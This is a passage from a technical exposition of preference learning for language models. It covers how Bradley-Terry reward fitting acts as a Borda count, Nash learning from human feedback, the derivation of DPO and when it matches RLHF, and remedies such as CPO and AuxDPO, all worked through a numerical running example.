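The labels don't record how strongly users prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from the information and 20% gain 10. The average effect is a gain of 1.2, but four in five labels go against the information, so the fitted reward is 1.39 lower for a response that includes it than for one that doesn't. The labels would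 be the same if the 20% gained 1,000 instead of 10.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the order of average utilities. The Borda order can differ from it even when the majority agrees with average utility on every pair. This happens with the five raters above if the three value A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0 and the two value them at 0, 2 and 1. The averages are 6, 1.4 and 0.4, which agrees with every majority, but the fit still puts B first. The two orders do agree when hidden context acts as independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution for every response. As Siththaranjan and colleagues concede, average utility isn't always the better goal, because it can let a few people with extreme preferences decide the outcome.

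An experiment on synthetic data tested the Borda prediction directly. Each alternative was a number *a* between 0 and 1 with utility *a*, except that above 0.8 the utility was either 2*a* or 0 with equal chance. Average utility therefore rises steadily with *a*. Borda count, however, places the alternatives above 0.8 level with those around 0.4, because they lose to almost everything else half the time. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda count.

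Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested language-model reward models on the HH-RLHF dataset, which combines comparisons in which raters judged helpfulness with others in which they judged harmlessness. They measured how often the reward models preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into harmful output. The rate was 52.4% after training on the helpfulness labels, 3.7% on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% on both. Almost any form of averaging would produce an intermediate value, so the result confirms that pooling matters but not that Borda count is the mechanism. Predicting a distribution of scores for each response, and comparing responses by the low end of that distribution, reduced the rate to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons was 66.2% with this method, against 68.2% for the standard model trained on both sets.

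DPO has the same problem, even though it skips the reward model. Mohri and Zhong cite 2026 work by Gölz and co-workers, which found that DPO also acts in effect as a Borda count.

### Nash learning from human feedback

The main alternative drops the assumption that each response has a score. Munos and colleagues train a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts P(y ≻ y′). The training loss is still cross-entropy on the labels, but the log-odds no longer have to be a difference of rewards. In the cycle, a preference model can reduce the loss to the label entropy of 0.637, whereas a reward model can't get below 0.693. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the result doesn't depend on how often each pair appears in the dataset, as long as every pair appears.

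When preferences form a cycle, no response is best, so Munos and colleagues compare policies instead. The preference for π over π′ is the probability that a rater prefers a response from π to one from π′:

P(π ≻ π′) = Σ π(y) π′(y′) P(y ≻ y′).

Their regularised version subtracts a KL penalty for one policy and adds one for its opponent:

P_β(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − β KL(π || π_ref) + β KL(π′ || π_ref).

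This defines a game between two players who each choose a policy. Their payoffs, P_β(π ≻ π′) and P_β(π′ ≻ π), sum to one. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Because the game is symmetric, it has an equilibrium in which both players use the same policy, π_N.

If the opponent π′ is fixed, its penalty is a constant. The player then maximises P(π ≻ π′) − β KL(π || π_ref), which is the usual KL-regularised objective with the reward r(y) = P(y ≻ π′). The formula for the target distribution gives the best reply, and at equilibrium the opponent is π_N itself:

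π_N(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( P(y ≻ π_N) / β ).

Munos and colleagues prove that this equilibrium exists and is unique for every β > 0. Uniqueness comes down to a cancellation. Suppose that π₁ and π₂ both satisfy the equation. Take logarithms, subtract one equation from the other, and subtract the average under π₂ from the average under π₁:

KL(π₁ || π₂) + KL(π₂ || π₁) = (1/β) [ P(π₁ ≻ π₁) − P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − P(π₂ ≻ π₁) + P(π₂ ≻ π₂) ].

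Any policy beats itself half the time, and the two middle terms sum to one, so the bracket is ½ − 1 + ½ = 0. Both divergences are therefore zero, so the policies are identical. The argument does not require the preferences to be transitive.

The equilibrium and the reward-based target differ clearly in the cycle:

| β | Target from the flat fitted reward (A, B, C) | Nash equilibrium (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
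| 0.1 | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.463, 0.236, 0.301) |
| 0.01 | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.343, 0.315, 0.342) |
| Towards 0 | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |

Against the reference policy, an opponent that always writes C wins 53.3% of comparisons. Against the even mixture, no opponent wins more than half.

π_N is always the KL-regularised optimum for the reward r(y) = P(y ≻ π_N), but this reward depends on the equilibrium policy, which is unknown before training. The reward that minimises label cross-entropy matches win rates against the dataset's distribution q through the logistic function. The two rewards generally differ, even if Bradley-Terry is exactly true. With the original rewards (0, 1, 2) and β = 1, the equilibrium is (0.427, 0.316, 0.257), while π* is (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). Part of the gap comes from scale, because win rates lie between 0 and 1 while rewards are unbounded. Changing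 β in the reward objective can't close the gap completely, because the equilibrium win rates rise by 0.210 from A to B and by 0.196 from B to C, whereas the rewards rise by equal steps.

Munos and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when the available policies are limited. In their example, preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model, three responses have rewards of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must give the first response twice the probability of the second. Mixing only the first two responses gives the highest average reward, 0.732. Always writing the third gives an average reward of 0.693 but beats that mixture with probability 50/99. The two measures disagree because average reward counts the size of each win on the log-odds scale, while win rate doesn't.

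They also argue that the equilibrium represents a divided population better. Their example has three types of rater, each with one firm preference. The three preferences form a cycle, and one type is slightly rarer than the others. Maximising the fitted reward then selects a single response every time, and a small change in the population can switch which response it selects. The equilibrium keeps the probability of each response close to one third. This contrast arises partly because the example omits the KL penalty. If the penalty were included with β fixed, the nearly equal rewards would keep the RLHF target near π_ref, and the target would also change smoothly with the population. The objection to RLHF would then be that it barely uses the preferences.

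Nash learning does not recover strength of preference. In the Pell Grant example, with two possible answers and a small penalty, both the equilibrium and the fitted reward favour the answer preferred by the 80% majority. In the example with five raters, the fitted reward favours B, but the equilibrium moves towards A as β shrinks because A wins a majority against each alternative.

Munos and colleagues propose an algorithm, Nash-MD, to find the equilibrium. Each step improves the policy against a geometric mixture of itself and the reference policy, so the algorithm doesn't need to store earlier policies. For policies stored as explicit tables of probabilities, they prove that KL(π_N || π_T) is at most 8 / (β²(T + 1)) after T steps. At β = 0.1, this bound falls below 0.01 only after about 80,000 steps.

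In a summarisation experiment judged by the language model PaLM 2 Large, the strongest Nash-MD version beat an RLHF baseline in 59.8% of comparisons. A policy trained only to beat the fixed reference model won 14.8% against the same baseline, so the choice of opponent mattered a great deal. Munos and colleagues do not claim the experiment shows that Nash learning is better than RLHF, because the two methods used different learned preference models, whose quality also affects the result.

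## The change of variables that makes the two coincide

The formula for π* gives the optimal policy for any reward. DPO inverts this formula to write each reward in terms of its optimal policy, so the cross-entropy loss on preference labels can train that policy directly.

### The derivation

Rafailov and colleagues get from the RLHF objective to the DPO loss in five steps.

1. Start from the optimal policy for a reward r:

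   π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z.

2. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

   r(y) = β log( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β log Z.

3. Write the same equation for a second response y′ and subtract. The term β log Z appears in both and cancels:

   r(y) − r(y′) = β log( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) − β log( π*(y′)/π_ref(y′) ).

4. Insert this difference into the Bradley-Terry model:

   P(y preferred to y′) = σ( β log( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) − β log( π*(y′)/π_ref(y′) ) ).

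5. Replace π* with the policy in training, π, and take the average log loss over labelled pairs, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one:

   L_DPO(π) = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) ) − β log( π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ) ) ].

The cancellation in step 3 makes the method practical, because computing Z would require a sum over every possible response. Z cancels because people compare responses to the same prompt. If they rated single responses on an absolute scale, the rating would depend on r(y) itself, and β log Z would remain. The Z terms would also remain if people compared responses to two different prompts, because each prompt has its own Z. Z does cancel for rankings of several responses to one prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues derive a version of the loss for them.

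The first four steps describe the optimal policy. The fifth applies the formula to a policy that may be far from optimal for the reward behind the labels. Any such policy is still optimal for its implicit reward, r̂(y) = β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ). Training starts with π = π_ref, so the implicit reward is zero for every response and the loss on every pair is log 2 ≈ 0.693.

In the running example at β = 1, the target policy (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) has these implicit rewards:

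A: log(0.179/0.5) = −1.027

B: log(0.292/0.3) = −0.027

C: log(0.529/0.2) = 0.973

The difference between C and A is 0.973 + 1.027 = 2, as in the original rewards, and neighbouring responses differ by 1. The policy therefore predicts the labels with the same probabilities as before, 0.731 and 0.881.

As Lambert shows, the code is short. It subtracts the log-probabilities, multiplies by β and applies the log of the logistic function. The reference policy doesn't change, so the code can compute that policy's log-probabilities once, before training.

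### What an update does

The gradient follows from that of the label loss. The reference policy is fixed, so the gradient of the implicit reward is β ∇ log π(y), and one label contributes

∇ℓ = −β σ( r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w) ) ( ∇ log π(y_w) − ∇ log π(y_l) ).

A gradient descent step raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. As in training a reward model, the step weights each label by the predicted probability of the opposite label. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the loss without this weight can cause the language model to degenerate.

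The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards. Lambert warns that the probability of the preferred response can therefore fall during training, as long as that of the rejected response falls faster. Such a fall is sometimes correct. From π_ref to π* at β = 1, B's implicit reward rises by 1 relative to A's, but B's probability drops from 0.300 to 0.292 because C's probability increases.

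### Policies and rewards match one to one

When policies give every response positive probability and rewards are finite, every reward has a policy that represents it, and different policies have different implicit rewards. DPO's change of variables therefore loses nothing.

Take any reward r and compute its optimal policy. By step 2, the implicit reward of that policy is r(y) − β log Z, which differs from r only by a constant for the prompt. Now go the other way. Take any full-support policy π and compute the optimal policy for its implicit reward. The numerator is

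π_ref(y) exp( log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ) = π(y),

and since these numbers already sum to one, Z = 1 and the result is π itself. So each policy corresponds to exactly one reward function, up to a constant per prompt, and each such family of rewards to exactly one policy.

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by such a constant. Subtracting β log Z gives one reward from each set of equivalent rewards. For the rewards (0, 1, 2), the result is (−1.027, −0.027, 0.973) at β = 1 and (−0.806, 0.194, 1.194) at β = 3. The differences between answers are the same in both cases. The absolute levels don't indicate quality, so we can use implicit rewards to rank answers to the same prompt but not to compare answers to different prompts.

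### The theorem and its premises

Suppose that π_ref gives every response positive probability and that all of the following hold for each prompt:

1. The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with some finite reward r*.
2. The compared pairs connect all the responses, so that a chain of comparisons leads from any response to any other.
3. The loss weights the two possible labels on each pair by their true population frequencies.
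4. The policy class contains the target policy π* for r*, and the reward class contains r* up to a constant.
5. Both methods use the same β and the same π_ref.
6. Both methods optimise exactly, including both stages of RLHF.

Then DPO and RLHF have the same unique optimum, π*.

The expected label loss equals the entropy of the labels plus an average divergence between the true and predicted label probabilities. By step 4 of the derivation, π* makes this divergence zero on every pair. Any other minimiser must do the same, so its implicit reward must reproduce the true reward difference on every compared pair. Premise 2 extends this to all pairs, and the one-to-one match then implies that π* is the only minimiser. By the same argument, the first stage of RLHF returns r* plus a constant, which the second stage converts into π*.

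Mohri and Zhong express part of this argument in learning-theory terms. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the class contains r*, one function can achieve the lowest possible logistic loss on every pair at once. Otherwise, fitting one pair better may require fitting another worse.

The first and third premises ensure that both methods find the policy for the labellers' true reward. Without these two premises, the methods still agree with each other if the classes are unrestricted and the label loss has a finite minimiser. For example, when a fifth of the labels are random clicks, both methods give C a probability of 0.436 at β = 1. When the labels form an evenly sampled cycle, both return the reference policy.

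RLHF and DPO produce different policies when their β values differ, but it is easy to convert one policy into the other. With the original rewards, RLHF at β = 1 gives C a probability of 0.529, while DPO at β = 3 gives it 0.298. Cubing the DPO policy's ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) for each y, multiplying by π_ref(y) and renormalising gives the RLHF policy.

Only the optima of the two objectives coincide. The next table shows the RLHF objective J (to be maximised) and the expected DPO loss (to be minimised) for five policies at β = 1, assuming equal numbers of labels for the three pairs.

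| Policy (A, B, C) | J(π) | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.700 | 0.693 |
| Too little A: (0.10, 0.32, 0.58) | 1.003 | 0.530 |
| Too little C: (0.23, 0.37, 0.40) | 0.994 | 0.525 |
| Target: (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) | 1.027 | 0.510 |
| Always C | 0.391 | infinite |

The target policy is best in both columns, but the two intermediate policies swap ranks, so RLHF and DPO would choose differently if training could choose only between those two. J averages over the policy's own responses, so an error on C, which should make up more than half of them, lowers J more than an error on A. The DPO loss averages over the pairs in the dataset, where A and C appear equally often. A policy that always writes C has an infinite DPO loss because 12% of labels on (A, C) favour A, and the policy gives those labels zero probability.

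### Equivalence through maximum likelihood

Swamy and colleagues prove versions of the equivalence that hold for any preference dataset. They distinguish global reward models, which take the whole response as input and output a single score, from local ones, which use a policy to score a response by summing the log-probabilities it assigns to the tokens.

Their first theorem leaves out the reference policy and replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, so the second stage maximises E_{y∼π}[r(y)] + H(π). It assumes exact optimisation and classes that are isomorphic, meaning that the global models can represent exactly the same reward functions as the local ones. Fitting either class to the labels by maximum likelihood then gives the same function. Since that function is local, it equals log π̂(y) for some policy π̂ in the class, and the second stage maximises

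E_{y∼π}[ log π̂(y) ] + H(π) = −KL(π || π̂).

The maximum is zero, at π = π̂. Reinforcement learning with the reward model therefore gives the same policy as training directly on the labels.

With a reference policy and β = 1, the second theorem needs a further assumption. The fitted reward is still log π̂(y), but the optimum under the KL penalty is now proportional to π_ref(y) π̂(y). In the example, the labels give π̂ = (0.090, 0.245, 0.665). Multiplying by the reference policy and renormalising gives (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), the same target as before. A neural network that can represent both factors may not be able to represent their normalised product. Swamy and colleagues therefore assume that the policy class contains the best policies over all distributions, both with and without the reference.

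They also give an example of a stronger equivalence, in which the updates themselves agree. SPIN treats a human demonstration as the preferred response and the policy's own sample as the rejected one. With a linear loss, its gradient equals that of supervised fine-tuning plus a term proportional to the average of ∇ log π(y) over the policy's own samples. That average is always zero, so the two methods make the same expected update at every policy, whatever the policy class, which is not true of DPO and RLHF.

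If the conditions of the theorems held in practice, training on fresh samples scored by a reward model would not help, because the scores contain only information already in the labels. Swamy and colleagues tested this on a summarisation task with Pythia language models. The policies and reward models started from the same supervised fine-tuned checkpoint and learned from the same preference data. For the online version, they drew 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. The offline version ran DPO on the original pairs with the same hyperparameters.

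Online training still clearly outperformed offline training with GPT-4o as judge. A round of online training starting from the offline policy also improved its score on a regularised likelihood objective that needs no judge. Offline training had therefore not reached the best available policy by that measure.

### Must the optimum favour the preferred response?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the equivalence needs another premise. According to their theorem, DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the RLHF optimum gives the preferred response in every pair a higher probability than the rejected one.

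Write δ_π = log π(y_w) − log π(y_l) for a policy's log-odds in favour of the preferred response, and δ_ref for those of the reference. From the formula for the target policy,

δ_π* = δ_ref + ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) ) / β.

The proposed condition, δ_π* > 0, fails when the reference assigns the rejected response so much more probability than the preferred one that the reward term can't offset the difference.

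The running example meets the condition at β = 1 but not at β = 3, where exp(r/β) takes the values 1, 1.396 and 1.948, and Z is 1.308.

| Response | π_ref | π* at β = 3 | π*/π_ref | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.382 | 0.764 | −0.806 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.320 | 1.067 | 0.194 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.298 | 1.489 | 1.194 |

People prefer C to A in 88% of comparisons, yet the RLHF optimum produces A more often than C. The population optimum of DPO is the same policy. Its implicit rewards differ by 1 and 2, so they reproduce every label probability, and no policy can have a lower expected loss. In DPO, the predicted preference depends on how much each response's probability rose or fell relative to the reference. C became about one and a half times as likely and A about a quarter less likely, which is enough to match the labels even though A is still more likely than C.

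So the two methods share the fault, if it is one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in their appendices that the substitution behind DPO is valid whatever the sign of δ_π*, and that RLHF can also prefer the rejected response. But they maintain that DPO's optimum still differs from RLHF's, because DPO's loss always pushes the preferred response upwards.

This argument changes the labels partway through. To prove that the condition is necessary, Yang and colleagues start from π*, shift a little probability from the rejected response to the preferred one, and show that the loss falls, but they count only labels for the preferred response. For example, at β = 3, a shift might raise the difference in implicit reward between C and A from 2 to 2.6. If all the labels on that pair favour C, its loss falls from 0.127 to 0.072. Once the 12% of labels that favour A are included, the loss rises from 0.365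 to 0.382.

With one-sided labels, the proposed condition isn't sufficient for the equivalence. The condition holds at β = 1, but raising the difference from 2 to 2.2 still lowers the one-sided loss from 0.127 to 0.105, so π* isn't the optimum there either. In the other direction of the proof, Yang and colleagues use the population frequencies, which make their condition unnecessary.

The comparison is also uneven because it gives RLHF the true reward and DPO only the one-sided labels. A reward model trained on the same labels would have no finite optimum either. Mohri and Zhong support the more general conclusion by proving that a regularised RLHF objective and the corresponding ranking loss share an optimum for a family of penalties, with no condition on which response the optimum favours.

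A developer who wants the optimum to favour C can lower β. In the example, any β below 2/0.916 = 2.18 is enough for both RLHF and DPO.

δ_π* < 0 is also a doubtful sign of misalignment in a real language model. The probability of a whole response tends to shrink with length. A model can give a short, poor answer more probability than any one wording of a good answer and still write good answers most of the time, because the probabilities of their many wordings add up.

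Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of the pairs in their dataset violate the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The reference log-odds have a standard deviation of 46.69, while the reward term averages only 0.20, so δ_π* usually has the same sign as δ_ref. At β = 0.1, a reward term of 0.20 means a reward difference of 0.02, at which people would prefer the better response only 50.5% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model. The reward scores are probably on some other scale, which makes the violation rate hard to interpret. With a reward difference of 2, as between C and A, the reward term would be 20. There would then be fewer violations, but still many if the log-odds are spread around zero.

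### Weak gradients in finite training

Yang and colleagues' argument is stronger for training runs of limited length. Suppose that every label on a pair favours y_w, but the reference strongly favours y_l. The DPO loss falls as soon as δ_π rises above δ_ref, long before the policy favours y_w. As δ_π rises, the gradient weight σ(−β(δ_π − δ_ref)) shrinks. For a pair one standard deviation below zero in their data, with δ_ref = −46.7 and β = 0.1, the weight starts at 0.5 and has dropped to about 0.009 by the time the policy makes the two responses equally probable.

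The loss on the pair is convex in δ_π and continues to fall, so this region contains no false minimum. But a run can end there, and a developer who watches only the loss would have no warning. The gradient is weak there because the implicit reward already predicts the label with a probability of 99%, which leaves little to correct under the Bradley-Terry model. Whether training has stopped too early depends on the goal, which may be to predict preferences, as in DPO, or to make the preferred text more probable in absolute terms.

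Yang and colleagues tested the effect by deliberately degrading the reference policy, fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. They then ran preference training on the rest. During DPO training, the share of pairs in which the policy had improved on the reference but still favoured the rejected response rose, then fell only part of the way back. With their own method, the share fell quickly.

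On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers against a baseline, DPO's length-controlled win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, compared with 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3% for their method. These large differences suggest that DPO recovers slowly from a bad starting point. The experiment doesn't test the equivalence, because it has no RLHF run with the same spoiled reference.

### A remedy that changes the objective

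Their method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), starts from a different RLHF objective. It adds γ times the average of δ_π over the labelled pairs, which rewards the policy directly for favouring preferred responses. Yang and colleagues derive the condition for the optimum, approximate the unknown probabilities in it with those of the reference, and obtain the loss

L_CPO = −E[ log σ( β(δ_π − δ_ref) − m ) ], with m = γ ( 1/π_ref(y_w) + 1/π_ref(y_l) ).

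The margin m makes the policy overshoot the DPO target. For C and A at β = 3, the reciprocals sum to 5 + 2 = 7. By the paper's formula, δ_π rises from −0.250 to −0.250 + 7γ/3, so any γ above about 0.107 makes C more probable than A.

This guarantee again depends on one-sided labels. The algorithm subtracts the margin for whichever response a label favours, so the margin pushes towards A for the 12% of labels that favour A. On a dataset with only this pair, minimising the expected loss at γ = 0.107 gives δ_π = −0.036, which leaves A slightly ahead. A larger γ fixes this case, but the published threshold isn't sufficient for noisy labels.

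The formula also has a problem with long responses. If a response has 100 tokens, each with a probability of about one half, 1/π_ref is about 10³⁰. Yang and colleagues use γ = 0.25. Unless the implementation rescales the reciprocals, m dominates the loss and every pair has a gradient weight of practically 1. CPO would then resemble the unweighted objective that Rafailov and colleagues warned about.

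With an ordinary reference policy, CPO's gains over DPO are modest on AlpacaEval 2 (a length-controlled win rate of 26.6% against 25.1%) and larger on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts (32.6% against 28.9%). Replacing negative values of δ_ref with zero in the DPO loss tests whether they are the main problem. Under a newer judge, this version reached a length-controlled win rate of 23.9%, against 34.0% for CPO, so most of CPO's advantage over it must come from some other effect of CPO's margin.

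Yang and colleagues also propose a stricter version, E-CPOC, which requires δ_π to be at least some chosen γ for every pair. The exact correction depends on the true reward difference, which is unknown, so they use the correction for a difference of zero, the largest that could be necessary. Their theorem guarantees only that δ_π is at least as large as under RLHF with the same constraint, although they describe the two as equivalent. For example, for C and A at β = 3, with γ = 0.1 and a sharp constraint, constrained RLHF would make C 1.11 times as probable as A, while the target of E-CPOC makes it 2.15 times as probable. They have not yet tested E-CPOC in experiments.

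## When the policy class cannot represent the optimum

DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the policy class contains the target policy π*. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can represent only some distributions over responses, and π* is usually not one of them. Training can then only approximate π*, and the two methods can produce different approximations.

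Reinforcement learning picks the available policy with the smallest KL(π || π*), a reverse KL over responses that weights errors by how often the policy writes each response. The corresponding formula for DPO comes from Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. With unlimited labels, DPO minimises

Σ n(y, y′) KL( p*(y ≻ y′) || p_π(y ≻ y′) ),

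where n(y, y′) is the number of comparisons of the pair, p* is the true preference probability and p_π is the probability that the policy's implicit reward predicts. This is a forward KL over labels, although Gopalan and colleagues call it a reverse KL. If π* is available, it makes every term zero and the counts don't matter. If it isn't, the counts determine the compromise between pairs.

### A policy with one parameter

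Suppose that in the running example the developer can train only one number, θ, and the policy is

π_θ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( θ φ(y) ), with φ = (0, 1, 1) for A, B and C.

Raising θ moves probability from A to B and C but keeps the ratio of B to C at 3 to 2, as in the reference policy, so no θ produces π* = (0.179, 0.292, 0.529).

For reinforcement learning, B and C act as a single response with reward 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. The reference policy splits its probability evenly between A and this combined response, and the log-odds of the combined response under π_θ are θ. The formula for the target distribution therefore gives θ = 1.4/β, or 1.4 at β = 1. If the reward is correct, how often people compared each pair does not affect θ.

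In DPO, the implicit rewards of B and C both exceed that of A by βθ, so the policy predicts that each beats A with probability σ(βθ). The true probabilities are 0.731 for B and 0.881 for C. At β = 1, the best fit is θ = 1 if the data contain only B–A pairs and θ = 2 if they contain only C–A pairs. Labels on (B, C) do not affect the fit, because every policy in the class predicts 50% for that pair.

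| Training at β = 1 | Compared pairs | θ | Policy (A, B, C) | J(π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL on the true reward | Any | 1.40 | (0.198, 0.481, 0.321) | 0.927 |
| DPO | B–A only | 1.00 | (0.269, 0.439, 0.292) | 0.913 |
| DPO | C–A only | 2.00 | (0.119, 0.528, 0.352) | 0.905 |
| DPO | Even mix | 1.42 | (0.194, 0.484, 0.322) | 0.927 |
| DPO | Both responses drawn from π_ref | 1.33 | (0.209, 0.475, 0.316) | 0.927 |

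The even mix happens to come close to 1.4 because two opposing effects nearly cancel. It gives C more weight than reinforcement learning does, which raises θ, but it averages probabilities instead of rewards, which lowers θ because the logistic curve flattens as differences grow. When the reference policy supplies both responses, B–A and C–A pairs occur in the ratio 3 to 2, the same weights as in reinforcement learning, so only the second effect remains and θ is 1.33. With rewards a tenth as large, the curve is almost straight over the relevant range, and both methods give 0.140.

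Both values of θ are proportional to 1/β, so DPO trained only on C–A pairs moves 2/1.4 ≈ 1.43 times as far as reinforcement learning, whatever the value of β.

The drops in score are modest in this example. The best policy in the class scores 0.100 below the unrestricted optimum of 1.027, and the worst mix of pairs lowers the score by another 0.022. DPO on any of these datasets also beats the untrained reference policy, which scores 0.700. In other problems, the drops can be large, and DPO can fail to beat the reference policy.

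### How DPO can lower the reward

Gopalan and colleagues construct a case in which DPO makes the policy worse than the one it started from. Three responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy again has one parameter, but raising it makes the first response more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely:

π_θ ∝ (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1).

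Of 60 comparisons, 50 are between the first and third responses, and the other two pairs have five each. People prefer the first response to the third 73% of the time. The policy can fit those labels only by raising θ, which also makes the best response less likely. Fitting all 60 comparisons gives θ = 0.40 and the policy (0.47, 0.21, 0.32), and the average reward falls from 1.00 to 0.90. With ten comparisons of each pair, θ is −0.43 and the average reward rises to 1.17.

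These results assume unlimited labels, preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model and exact optimisation. They also assume that the reference policy covers every response and that every pair occurs in the data. More labels in the same proportions or a better optimiser would therefore not help.

Reinforcement learning on the true reward can't fail in this way if the reference policy belongs to the class. The reference has a KL penalty of zero, so its objective value equals its average reward. The best policy in the class has an objective value at least as high, and its average reward is at least its objective value because the KL penalty is never negative.

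For small moves away from the reference policy, Gopalan and colleagues also derive where reinforcement learning goes. They approximate the average reward by a straight line in the parameters and the KL penalty by a quadratic, which gives

θ_RL ≈ θ_0 + (1/β) F⁺ E_{y∼π_ref}[ r(y) ∇ log π_ref(y) ].

θ_0 is the starting point and F⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the policy responds to each parameter. The step is the natural policy gradient, a standard update in reinforcement learning. With one parameter, it reduces to the reference policy's covariance between the reward and φ, divided by β times its variance of φ. In the running example this is 0.35/0.25 = 1.4, which happens to be exact.

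It follows that many different rewards lead to the same policy. In the running example, reinforcement learning reaches θ = 1.4 for the rewards (0, 1, 2), for (0, 1.4, 1.4) and even for (0, 3, −1), because the policy can act only on the average of B and C. Two rewards lead to the same local solution if and only if their difference δ satisfies

E_{y∼π_ref}[ δ(y) ∇ log π_ref(y) ] = 0.

DPO has to fit the individual preferences even where the policy can't act on them.

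### Extra variables for what the policy cannot express

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds a free correction δ(y) to the implicit reward of each response and trains it together with the policy. The correction must satisfy the condition above, so it can absorb only the parts of the reward that would not change the reinforcement learning solution. After training, the developer discards δ and keeps the policy.

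In the running example, with δ(A) set to zero, the condition becomes 0.3 δ(B) + 0.2 δ(C) = 0, so the corrections have the form (0, −2c, 3c). Matching both preferences at β = 1 requires

θ − 2c = 1 and θ + 3c = 2,

which gives c = 0.2 and θ = 1.4. The proportions of the two kinds of pair no longer matter, as long as both occur. With B–A pairs alone there is one equation for two unknowns, just as a separate reward model would have no information about C.

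The guarantee for AuxDPO relies on the local approximation and holds for large β. In the three-response case above, AuxDPO reaches θ = −0.50 with both sets of counts, which matches the approximate formula at β = 1, and the average reward rises to 1.20. But the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective is close to −1.0, with an average reward of 1.42. AuxDPO removed the dependence on the counts and moved the policy in the right direction, but only about halfway to the optimum.

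The constraint is harder to apply to a large language model. The theory uses a correction for every possible response, and since there are more responses than parameters, many non-zero corrections satisfy the constraint. But a training set of n pairs has only 2n responses, usually far fewer than the model has parameters. Their gradients are then generally linearly independent, so the only correction that satisfies the constraint exactly on the dataset is δ = 0, which turns AuxDPO back into DPO. The theorem does not cover the version for large models, in which Gopalan and colleagues replace the exact constraint with a penalty on each batch and add a term that keeps δ away from zero.

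AuxDPO still did well in experiments with three models trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The experiments measured how often each model gave the better of two responses a higher score on other benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, DPO improved the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 14.3% relative to the starting model, and AuxDPO improved it by 32.4%. For Qwen3-0.6B, DPO reduced accuracy by 8.2% and AuxDPO raised it by 18.4%. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote its own answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, its accuracy was 25.4% before preference training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO.

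AuxDPO also had a larger advantage when Gopalan and colleagues trained only the last layer or a small adapter, as expected under misspecification. However, none of these experiments includes an RLHF run, so they don't show whether AuxDPO moves a language model towards the RLHF solution. AuxDPO also loses part of DPO's appeal, because memory use rose from about 29 to 82 GiB on most of the GPUs used for the 8-billion-parameter model.

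### Which method wins under which limitation

So far the reward has been correct and only the policy limited. The reward model can be limited too, and then RLHF may perform worse than the alternative. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the two methods for each combination, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. They judge the final policies by the KL-regularised objective J with the true reward.

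The running example illustrates all four cases. Suppose C–A pairs outnumber B–A pairs nine to one, and the reward model can only score responses as wφ(y), which gives B and C the same reward. The entries are values of J at β = 1.

| | Reward model unrestricted | Reward model limited to wφ |
|---|---|---|
| Policy unrestricted | RLHF 1.027, DPO 1.027 | RLHF 0.913, DPO 1.027 |
| Policy limited to θφ | RLHF 0.927, DPO 0.913 | RLHF 0.913, DPO 0.913 |

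Shi and colleagues prove that when only the policy is limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, because it recovers the true reward and then finds the best available policy for it. They also prove that when only the reward model is limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF, because it can reach π* without relying on a poor reward model. When both are limited and can express the same reward functions, RLHF and DPO give the same policy. This extends Swamy and colleagues' result for matching classes to preferences that neither class can fit. If both are limited and one class is strictly larger than the other, either method can do better, whichever class is larger.

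Their example with a limited policy class shows how large the gap can be. Two responses have a reward of 1 and a third has a reward of 0. The reference policy is uniform, and the policy can raise the log-odds of one good response against the bad one only by lowering those of the other good response by the same amount. If each pair is compared equally often, the labels for the two good responses cancel, so DPO stays at the uniform policy for every β, with an objective value of 0.667. Reinforcement learning at β = 0.1 reduces the probability of one good response almost to zero in order to suppress the bad one, and reaches 0.890.

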